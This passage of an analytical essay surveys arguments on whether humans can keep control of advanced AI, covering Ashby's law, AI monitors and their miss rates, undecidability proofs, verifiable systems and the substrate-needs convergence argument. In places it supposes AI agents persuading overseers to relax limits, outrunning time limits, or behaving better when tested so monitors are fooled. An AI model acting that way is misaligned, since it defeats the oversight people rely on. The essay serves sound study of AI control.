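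This result is encouraging for testing because the size of the simulation depends on what the agent can do and observe, so a cleverer agent doesn't need a bigger simulation. But the designer must know this interface, which is realistic for a robot in a fenced-off part of a warehouse. It is less realistic for an agent with an email account, because the possible outcomes include any reply that anyone might send.

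### Aguirre's slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

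His main analogy is a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed. During an eight-hour night, 400 hours pass in the company, or ten working weeks. If she makes a decision every ten minutes of an eight-hour day, the company gets an average of one decision for every 25 hours of company time. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) retells how well-meaning staff find ways around her to keep the company working, and gradually take over her authority. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

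The delay condition from control theory leads to a similar conclusion. If a problem in the company doubles every thirty days of company time, it doubles every 14 hours of her time. A simple correction, proportional to the size of the problem, must then take effect within about 21 hours of her time.

Aguirre gives three arguments for his conclusion. Control is adversarial, so people would be competing against something faster and better at strategy. Even if the system shared their goals, the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition between developers, together with the economic rewards of delegation, weakens whatever controls they try to build.

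The argument about shared goals is the most distinctive because it does not depend on a hostile machine. In a *Clearer Thinking* interview (2025), Aguirre imagined being a willing employee who thinks a thousand times faster than his employer. The employer asks for a fusion reactor without saying whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. Waiting for an answer would feel like hours or days to the employee, so he would probably decide for himself. After enough decisions like this, the employer has a reactor that the employee chose. Aguirre compares the employee to parents, who try to keep their children safe but are not under the children's control.

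Real chief executives already oversee far more work than they can follow. A firm with 10,000 employees does 10,000 hours of work for every hour its chief executive works, and she controls it through budgets, deputies and audits. But her deputies, the auditors and the courts all work at the same speed as she does, whereas in Aguirre's company only other staff are fast enough to supervise the staff.

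Aguirre's five properties also demand more than keeping a system's effects within a chosen range. A system that nobody comprehends might still stay within that range if its surroundings confine it. So even if people cannot have all five properties, they would not necessarily lose control in this narrower sense. Aguirre leaves open one route to control, through systems that developers verify mathematically and make more capable only in small steps, but he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

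### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An overseer doesn't need to match a system's intelligence if the system has few permissions and works in a restricted environment with little access to anything outside it. Well-run firms already apply this principle in computer security by giving each program only the access its task requires.

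Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to give people time. They point out that organisations making important decisions about people, such as judging their risk of reoffending, still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason for the delay. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to happen on real roads without endangering people. They conclude that AI's largest economic and social effects will arrive over decades, and predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

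Testing is one of the controls that failed in their own examples. The software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals could withdraw the tool, but the tests that should have protected patients had misled the tool's owners.

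*AI as Normal Technology* considers superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent and rejects scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable, so it does not answer Aguirre's argument on his terms. It offers a worldview and a median prediction, which leaves open what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

### What Ashby's law implies for the disagreement

Under Ashby's law, the only disturbances that matter are those that can affect the outcomes a controller is meant to control, and an agent's intelligence matters only if it adds to them. If the email agent can grant at most forty refunds a day of at most £50 each, the shop cannot lose more than £2,000 a day through refunds, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is therefore a sound use of attenuation, and the law does not support the claim that a controller must always be as complex as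 the thing it controls.

That guarantee covers only the channels somebody has closed. The same agent also writes messages, and a twenty-word sentence drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has up to 10⁸⁰ versions. Most are nonsense or harmless, but no manager can prepare a separate response to every misleading one. A more capable agent may also use a channel in ways its designers didn't anticipate, which adds disturbances to Ashby's count even if the agent's formal permissions stay the same.

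An agent might persuade the people with authority over its limits to relax them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges this danger but argues that a decisive transfer of control would still have to pass through institutional and technical chokepoints. It also argues that a superintelligent system would need slow experiments to gain new knowledge, which would give people months or years to respond. This seems reasonable for drugs and materials but is less reassuring for software, where an experiment may take seconds.

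Aguirre's position fits the law best when a system has broad permissions and works much faster than its overseer. If the system runs at fifty times human speed, the overseer faces fifty times as many disturbances per hour but has no more responses available. Control is still possible under the law, because a single response, such as a shutdown or a physical barrier, can meet many disturbances. These measures help only if somebody uses them in time and the system can't get around them.

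Both sides would in practice limit what an AI system can do on its own. In the executive summary of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", powerful systems that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The two sides disagree more about whether companies and governments will keep such limits, which Ashby's law cannot settle. Aguirre expects competition to erode the limits, and wants hard legal caps on the computing power that AI developers may use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and ordinary caution to hold, and think drastic measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

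### Using AI to amplify the overseer

If an overseer has too little variety, another AI system can supply more. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra, all leading AI companies describe essentially this plan for superintelligence. Once AI systems can do much of the research on AI, the companies would shift a large part of that work from making AI systems more capable to protecting against them.

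An agent might take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. If a second system monitors it, catching 95 of the harmful actions and wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others, the manager's staff have about 1,100 reports to read. Without the monitor, they would have to check all million actions, which they could not do. At two minutes each, the reports take 37 hours, a day's work for five people.

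The five harmful actions that the monitor missed are among almost a million actions that nobody will read. Staff would have to read about 450,000 of these, chosen at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the five. They could instead plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. This works only if the planted actions resemble the real ones and neither system can tell them apart and behave better during the test.

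The manager must therefore control the monitor too. Whoever chose its training data and set its alarm threshold decides much of what she sees. If one company supplies both the agent and the monitor, its commercial interests may affect both. An amplifier also increases the power of whoever directs it, who may not be the person who bears the harm.

People could delegate safety research to early smarter-than-human systems only as long as they could trust the results, according to an older article from the Future of Life Institute. No one has yet shown that such trust would be justified. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman. Experiments in which weaker overseers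 judge stronger systems address part of this uncertainty.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the organisation building a system cannot be the only one to decide whether it is safe enough. Meaningful control also needs an independent outside body and enough time to intervene while it still makes a difference. At most AI laboratories today, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A better monitor would give them more information but no authority to act.

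### Delegating authority to a very different mind

Democracies already delegate power to bodies that most citizens could not run, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because the people who delegate can still monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Political theorists have assumed that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds, and Rost thinks nobody has examined this assumption because it has always held.

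Rost judges an imagined superintelligent system with limited authority to govern against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of people to correct the system, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. The system fails four of them. He thinks better institutional design could address the failures of scope and resilience. The other two failures seem to him to need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they could not effectively contest its power even if the system never abused that power.

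He treats every condition as necessary, so missing any one counts as failure, and he admits that existing institutions don't meet all six perfectly. Comparable minds also matter less when results are easy to check. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a solution is right. A central bank's decision on interest rates can't be checked this way, and neither could most decisions that people might hand to a superintelligent system.

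Rost's most useful point for control is that several checks can fail together. Suppose a parliament, a court, an auditor, a regulator and the press would each miss one serious error in ten. If they work independently, all five will miss only one error in 100,000. If none of them can understand the system and they all rely on the same technical report, all five could miss as many as one in ten, and more institutions would add very little variety.

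Rost also requires that the power to override a system not depend on abilities its overseers lack. A judge can order a company to disconnect a data centre without understanding the software it runs. To know when to give that order, she still needs evidence that she can understand and that the system has not influenced.

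## Proofs that some control is impossible, and what they leave open

A program that could read an AI system's code and predict whether the system will do harm would help a judge decide whether to disconnect a data centre. But results that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church published in 1936 imply that no program can do this correctly for all software. Several writers have concluded from this that people cannot control a sufficiently capable AI system. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion also depends on what these writers require of a controller.

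### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program doesn't always show which kind it is, since one that hasn't finished after a year may still finish later. The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes the text of any program and its input, and correctly determines whether that program will finish.

Suppose such a procedure existed as a program called Checker. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of another program as input. Contrary runs Checker to determine whether that other program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if Checker outputs "stops", and stops if Checker outputs "runs forever".

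Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text as input. If Checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Checker is wrong either way, so no version of Checker can always be right. The argument doesn't depend on the skill of Checker's author or the speed of the computer. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

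### From halting to harm

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result by proving that any property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so anyone can still check whether a program has more than 1,000 lines.

The usual proof puts a halting question inside another question. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, applies this method to harm. It supposes that a procedure called Harm can decide whether any given program, with any given input, will harm humans. It then combines a program T with a harmful action, such as emptying the shop's bank account. The combined program first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then carries out the harmful action.

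The combined program does harm if T stops, and never reaches the harmful step if T runs forever. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for any T, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program could imitate any other program, as an ordinary computer can, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as a strategy that blocks the program when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy would have to solve the harm problem, so they conclude that containment is impossible. They add that, by Rice's theorem, people might not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

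### Yampolskiy's dilemma

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) makes the broader point that AI safety research assumes the control problem has a solution, which nobody has proved. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

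Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, using a self-driving car as the example. If a passenger says "Please stop the car!", a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for a command, and takes the passenger to the gym because it has worked out that exercise would do them good.

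Yampolskiy argues that none of these types of control keeps people both safe and in charge: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." A car under explicit control can't obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions. A system that acted on what people would want if they were wiser would serve an imagined, improved humanity and might remake the present one to match. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

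He argues that misuse creates a similar dilemma. The system is unsafe if malicious people can direct it, but preventing them from doing so also takes away everyone else's freedom to use it as they see fit. He supports his case with results from many other fields. In control theory, for example, some systems have states that no signal can bring about, and others have internal states that no outside observer can work out.

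The "Disobey!" paradox proves less than it seems to. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe its conditions as degenerate and note that the same proof applies to controlling other humans, or even oneself. An army has not lost control of a soldier because he can't carry out the order "Disobey!" If control means keeping a system's effects within a chosen range, a car that stays parked when it receives a contradictory order is under control.

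The dilemma about delegation is more serious, but its force depends on whether people can take their authority back. A passenger who can cancel the trip to the gym has kept some control. A doctor can share her patient's wish to live and still be useful because she knows more medicine, which counts against Yampolskiy's further claim that a superintelligent adviser would have to hold different values from ours to be of much use.

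For implicit and aligned control, Yampolskiy describes a trade-off but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable, and the survey calls for more research on both. He also accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, and that a system with some capability given up could still be very beneficial while posing only limited risk. His pessimism depends on requiring certainty, because he holds that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. That seems too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is much better than one in ten.

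Nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable. Engineers often work without such proofs, testing a machine under gradually harder conditions. Such testing is less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Five kinds of impossibility result

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by what causes them. The last column of the table gives examples of what each kind leaves possible.

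| Kind | Cause of the limit | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No program or set of axioms settles every question | Rice's theorem | Proofs about particular systems |
| Indistinguishability | Different internal states produce the same observations | Unobservable states in control theory | Adding sensors that tell the states apart |
| Induction | Many different rules fit the same limited experience | "No free lunch" theorems, by which all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems | Learning that relies on assumptions about the world |
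| Trade-offs | No option achieves every aim in full | Arrow's theorem, by which no voting system has every desirable property | Choosing which aim to sacrifice |
| Intractability | An answer exists but takes too much time or memory to find | Testing every possible input to a large program | Smaller systems and approximate answers |

A manager is more likely to run into the limit on induction than Rice's theorem, which gets the most attention in this debate. If an agent has behaved well for a year, its record is consistent both with an agent that will always behave well and with one that will misbehave when it first handles a very large order. More records of small orders won't show which kind of agent it is.

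Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a trade-off that affects what an overseer can learn from explanations. They call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate, as accurately as they liked, the probability of every output the AI might give. Their measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce the right output from the input. Leaving out some small terms, they show that, on average,

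length of a completely faithful explanation + the AI's surprise at the right output ≥ complexity of the right output

Surprise here is a standard measure of poor prediction, in the same units as length. If the task is complex and the AI predicts well, a complete explanation must be long, but people can read only a limited amount. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that rules for AI should assume explanations are incomplete.

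The inequality is weak for short outputs. A 500-word reply is never much more complex than its own text, so the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than 500 words. A complete account of a language model would surely have to be far longer, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees are still possible. They leave open how high a probability would be enough.

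### Whether undecidable means uncontrollable

A question that is undecidable in general can still have an answer in each particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record holder with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. When their paper came out, about 40 other five-state programs remained unresolved, and nobody knew whether one of them would beat the record. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record, though the general busy beaver problem is still undecidable.

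Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that a superintelligent program is general, and that if one program can imitate all others, no procedure can predict what it will do with every possible input. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the program will ever receive an input whose effects nobody can predict. The reply also keeps their definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow everything harmless. A controller that is allowed to block harmless actions too doesn't have to solve the harm problem.

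Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions whether Rice's theorem applies to containment. Two programs can give the same outputs even though one briefly writes a secret to memory, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. If containment includes keeping secrets safe while the program runs, it depends on how the program works as well as on its outputs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so whether this kind of containment is decidable remains open. The objection is limited, because Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, and he suspects that his own version is undecidable too.

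Fox notes that Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties with a time limit. Anyone can check whether a program will do something within a million steps by running a copy on the same input for a million steps. For the shop's email agent, that input includes tomorrow's customer messages, which aren't available yet.

Real computers also have limited memory, so a program that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that checking which will happen would, in general, take a much bigger computer. Even a 300-bit memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

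For real systems, the difficulty is therefore usually that verification would take too much time or memory. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists recent results on how hard verification is. Known methods for verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, the memory needed can grow exponentially. Großmann stresses that these are worst cases and that particular systems may be much easier to verify.

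Some writers draw a modest conclusion from undecidability. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She argues that this is impossible, then recommends monitoring and risk management, which are forms of control in the ordinary sense.

Anders Sandberg, who announced a paper on the limits of control with Kocoglu and Veron, asked at the workshop in Louisville whether theoretical limits are informative. Some are, such as the delay condition from control theory, which depends on two quantities that an overseer can try to measure. Rice's theorem involves no such quantities and applies equally to a noughts-and-crosses program and a superintelligence, so it can't help her work out which of them she can control. It does help her judge sales claims. No tool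 can correctly sort every AI system into safe and unsafe, so she should ask which systems a company's tool gets wrong or leaves unclassified.

### Checkers that may refuse

A checker can avoid the halting problem by rejecting any program it can't verify. Linux, the operating system on most servers, uses one on small programs that run inside its core. The checker rejects a program unless it can show that the program will finish and use only permitted memory, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

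This approach is only practical if enough useful programs pass. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it can't work for superintelligence, because a system that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to be too general to verify with existing methods. That may be true of the whole system, but people can also check its actions one at a time.

Melo and colleagues describe such a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if the output fails, the system sends a safe substitute. For example, the shop could replace a rejected email with a standard reply. Every message that leaves the shop then meets the judge's standard, however the agent works internally. The filter uses extra computing and produces some unhelpful replies.

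The main difficulty is writing the judge. A refund limit takes one line of code, but nobody has a complete test for whether an email is misleading. The judge might also approve every message in a series that, taken together, misleads the customer. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that some language models could have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The models in the proof were constructed for that purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have such prompts. Großmann also cites experiments in which filters for malicious instructions did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context.

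### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues prefer that developers build verifiable systems from the start. Their method begins with a few components proven to have a property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems with that property. For example, if a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, its designer can add a final step that forces every answer to lie between 0 and 1.

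Harmlessness is harder to preserve in this way. As Großmann argues, individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. Two shops' pricing agents might each follow a sensible rule, such as charging slightly more than the other, and push prices up without limit.

Melo and colleagues particularly want AI systems that are certain to stop. A basic neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. A language model produces one piece of text after another and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that, after a set number of steps, forces the agent into a final state it cannot leave. Another option is to give the agent a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward it could earn.

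If a system is guaranteed to stop and its inputs have a fixed size, someone could in principle test every input. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a manageable number of possibilities. At a billion tests a second, one computer would need about 38 million years to test them all, and a million such computers would need about 38 years. Even a ten-character message has about 2⁸⁰ possible versions if each character takes eight bits.

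Built-in halting is more useful for limiting damage. An agent that must stop after an hour can't continue a mistake all week. But in that hour it could still email every customer, and it might start another program that the time limit doesn't cover. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and that a time limit reduces what it can do.

### Guaranteed safe AI

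*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed a more ambitious use of proofs. Its approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour will be acceptable in the model. The proof may also show that the chance of failure is below some limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

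In a warehouse, the model might describe how robots and people move, and the requirement might be that no robot comes within a metre of a person at more than walking pace. An AI system would have to submit each plan with a proof that it meets the requirement. A proof is easier to check than to find, so a simple program can check the work of a much more capable system. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a plan without a valid proof doesn't go ahead. The results on neural networks suggest that it will often be easier to prove something about a plan than about the network that produced it.

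The proof covers only what is in the model, and Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that we don't even know the axioms of the physical world. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. But a new disease that no earlier model would have included might later emerge. If it depends on a similar binding process, the same knowledge could help someone do harm.

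Errors in the model can easily create more risk than the proof rules out. Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million, but the model has a one in a hundred chance of leaving out something important. The real chance of an accident could then be as high as about one in a hundred. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which Sandberg wrote with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, makes the same point about risk estimates in general.

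Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that AI can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A guarantee is therefore more plausible for the warehouse than for the email agent, where the model would have to include how customers react to the agent's emails. Even in the warehouse, the robots should stop when their sensors detect something the model rules out, such as a person climbing over a barrier. Safety then depends on both the proof and a control loop fast enough to stop the robots in time. Forrest Landry's argument that such loops must eventually fail for a self-maintaining AI draws on theoretical limits of this kind.

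## The argument that self-sustaining machines would escape correction in the long run

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that self-maintaining machinery would eventually escape any control loop, even if it began with good goals. Remmelt Ellen learned the argument from him and published an account of it in *The Control Problem* (2023). They call it substrate-needs convergence, after the substrate, or material, that the machines are made of. They argue that machines would gradually change their surroundings to suit silicon and metal, because parts that have this effect last longer and leave more copies. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, concludes that people can be safe from such machinery only by not building it.

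The argument is about fully autonomous AI, which learns and maintains itself without people. Ellen would count an economy that had automated everything from mining to final assembly as an example. Nothing like this exists today, and even the most automated chip factory depends on miners, technicians and lorry drivers.

### The premises

Will Petillo summarised the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without taking a position on whether it is correct. It comes down to five premises:

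1. Self-maintaining, learning machinery keeps changing, and its parts affect their surroundings in ways that nobody, including the machinery itself, can fully foresee.
2. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from those that humans need to live.
4. A controller built into the machinery can track and correct only some of its effects, which is too few to cancel this selection.
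5. Artificial systems have a competitive advantage over living things.

If all five are true, harmful effects accumulate until the Earth is uninhabitable.

Suppose a fully automated industry makes cooling pumps for its own data centres. One batch has a coating that resists corrosion slightly better but slowly releases a poison into a nearby river. The factory records that these pumps last longer and makes more of them, so more poison enters the river even though no part of the industry has that goal.

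The more familiar worry, instrumental convergence, is that a system pursuing almost any goal will seek computing power and other resources to help reach it. Substrate-needs convergence requires no such planning. Ellen compares it to the evolution of feathers, which did not begin with dinosaurs that wanted to fly. He also gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that removes infected rats' fear of the smell of cat urine. Cats then eat the rats and spread the parasite. A rat is far more capable than a single-celled parasite, but it can't notice the infection or get rid of it.

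The third premise is weaker than it looks. Ellen gives the example that silicon melts only above 1,400 °C, while people have to stay near room temperature. He accepts that machines could measure and control temperature locally, but he is more concerned about countless other conditions that they couldn't control. Yet he also describes finished hardware as inert and stable under ordinary conditions, so it can run in the environment people live in. Making the hardware takes furnaces and toxic chemicals, but today's chip factories keep these indoors, with people living nearby.

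Petillo's example of the damage that industry has done to the environment is better evidence, because much of that damage was unintended. People have reduced some kinds of pollution, but Petillo thinks they have a reason to do so that machines would lack, since people die if their environment fails. Defenders of the theory accept that it would apply little, if at all, to bioengineered workers with the same biological needs as people.

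Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. Life took 3.7 billion years to produce a species that began a mass extinction. Ellen expects machines to be faster because they could reuse functions people had already built, copy code quickly and exactly, and reproduce hardware in days to months. These reasons make rapid change plausible, but he gives no calculation for the 500-year estimate.

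### Where correction is said to fall short

Ellen divides the work of a control loop into five steps (detect, model, simulate, compare and correct) and sees limits at every one.

Detection is limited because effects can spread beyond the particular places where sensors are. In a longer explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Control Problem*, Ellen adds that monitoring one piece of code takes several more pieces, each with its own side effects. He concludes that no system can track all of its own side effects. That seems right, but under Ashby's law a controller needs to track only the side effects that matter.

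The surroundings determine which effects matter. The pump's coating might be harmless in a sealed tank but deadly in a river. Petillo wrote an essay, *Lenses of Control*, on the importance of understanding a system in the context of its environment, as he recalls in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* (2024). Ellen argues that modelling is also limited because the model would have to cover code that the machinery hasn't learned yet, from inputs it hasn't received.

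To explain the limits of simulation, Petillo contrasts a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, but the paths of the three bodies are unpredictable in the long run because tiny errors in their measured positions grow exponentially. If the machinery's effects on the world behave more like the orbits, no simulation can show where they will lead in a century. But a controller that keeps measuring doesn't need to predict that far ahead. It has to correct each deviation before it grows too large to correct, so the condition on growth and delay from control theory matters more.

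For the comparison step, someone has to decide which effects count and how to weigh them. If the standard for the river covers only temperature and acidity, the poisonous pump passes. Correction also comes late, because the effects of a changed piece of code can spread while an inspector is still examining it. Ellen argues that the machinery can't pause all its code, because the inspector runs on the same machinery.

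Ellen says that the shortfalls multiply from one step to the next. If each of the five steps handled 90 per cent of harmful effects, and the steps failed independently, a single pass would deal with only 59 per cent. But a control loop repeats, and if every miss were random, an effect that lasted through ten passes would escape all of them only about once in 7,500 cases. An effect that the sensors cannot register escapes every time. Landry and Ellen's argument therefore depends on lasting blind spots, because random misses would not be enough.

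A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that error-correcting codes could keep copies of an AI system intact practically forever. Ellen replied that correcting errors at one level reveals little about errors at the level above. A code can restore a damaged file because it stores enough information to recover the original. It can confirm that a pump's design hasn't changed, but not that a new design is safe. Forbidding new designs is one possible remedy, but Ellen thinks machinery unable to adapt couldn't maintain itself for long.

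### A small model of selection against correction

The following model is only an illustration and does not come from Landry or Ellen. Suppose that in each generation, the number of harmful pumps grows by a fraction s relative to the ordinary ones, and that the controller catches and removes each harmful pump with probability c. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of harmful to ordinary pumps by

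(1 + s)(1 − c)

The harmful pumps die out if this is below 1, which requires c to be greater than s/(1 + s). The last column of the table shows how long they would take to grow from one per million ordinary pumps to one for every ordinary pump.

| Growth advantage per generation (s) | Share the controller must catch each generation (c) | Generations to parity if it catches none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 1.0% | about 1,388 |
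| 5% | more than 4.8% | about 283 |
| 20% | more than 16.7% | about 76 |
| 100% | more than 50% | about 20 |

The controller can keep the system stable without being nearly perfect. If harmful pumps have a growth advantage of 5 per cent, catching one in ten of them each generation halves their number about every 12 generations. If one new harmful pump also arises per million ordinary pumps each generation, the total settles at about 18 per million.

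At the same growth advantage, a variant that the controller never catches reaches parity in about 283 generations, however many other faults the controller removes. That would take about 24 years if a generation lasted a month, or 283 years if it lasted a year.

Ellen argues that correction selects for faults that escape detection. Suppose there are 1,000 detectable harmful pumps for every hidden one, and both kinds have the same growth advantage. If the controller catches 10 per cent of the detectable ones each generation, the two kinds are equally common after about 66 generations. An overseer who sees the number of detected faults falling could easily conclude that the industry is getting safer while the hidden harmful pumps multiply.

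He also expects selection to act against the controller, because its checks use resources that could go into growth. If safety checks take 2 per cent of a factory's output, a factory that drops them might grow about 2 per cent faster. The controller then has to catch both pumps that poison the river and factories that drop their checks.

The model tests only the premise about correction and assumes the others. It assumes that harmful pumps appear, that their copies have the same coating, and that their advantage stays constant for hundreds of generations. It also understates what the controller can do, because it treats every pump as a separate search. After finding one poisonous pump, the controller could recall every pump with the same design. Ellen lists standardisation as one reason machines would evolve quickly, but it would also make such recalls easier.

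A hidden variant might also become detectable as it spreads. Poison from one pump in a million may be too dilute to measure, but poison from one in a thousand kills fish. If the controller notices only then, it still has about 142 generations before parity, which is probably enough time to replace the pumps but not to reverse every kind of harm.

Landry sets a much stricter requirement in an essay that Roman Yen summarises in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*. A barrier between the machine ecosystem and the living one would have to be perfect for all time, because machines that got through a single small, brief gap would multiply and consume the living world. In the model, by contrast, one escape is disastrous only if the controller then catches too few of the escaped machine's descendants.

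### Objections and Ellen's replies

In response to Ellen's essay, a commenter called Mitchell asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and have evolved to listen to them, while self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people. Machinery that refused to listen could also do far more harm than a child who refuses, possibly worldwide. Mitchell answered that alignment research tries to design into machines the willingness to listen that evolution gave children. He suggested protecting the machines' restraint with so many safeguards that it would break down only if all of them failed at once.

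Ellen accepted that this was the aim of alignment research but doubted that the safeguards would last. He argued that redundancy works in aircraft software because engineers know what they must protect and conditions are fairly stable, whereas self-modifying machinery would keep changing in ways its original safeguards did not anticipate. This is a good reason to distrust fixed safeguards, but it is less persuasive against safeguards that are updated, unless every update leaves the same blind spot.

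A reader of Petillo's summary objected that small errors do not have to add up to a disaster. People keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by using spare capacity and backups, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. Another participant replied by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Failures tend to occur where nobody thought to look. But the aircraft landed safely, and regulators grounded similar ones for inspection. The case shows that blind spots persist and that an outside controller can often correct them after the first failure, if people survive it.

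Mitchell gave the sacred cow as an example of a norm that people keep to their own disadvantage, since most Hindus have declined to eat cattle for a very long time although cattle would provide them with food. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows and people benefit each other and need similar conditions. Another commenter noted that the norm also has economic benefits, because a family with too little land to graze a cow can let it wander and feed on other people's land. Among machines, restraint would have to be almost universal, because even a small group that kept expanding could kill everyone.

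Ellen's point about time fits poorly with his expectation that machines will evolve within centuries. Generations are a fairer measure than years, and 4,000 years is only about 160 human generations. In the model, an uncaught variant with a 5 per cent advantage would grow from one in a million to about one in 400 over that time. The example therefore shows that a norm can last a long time, but it cannot rule out slow erosion.

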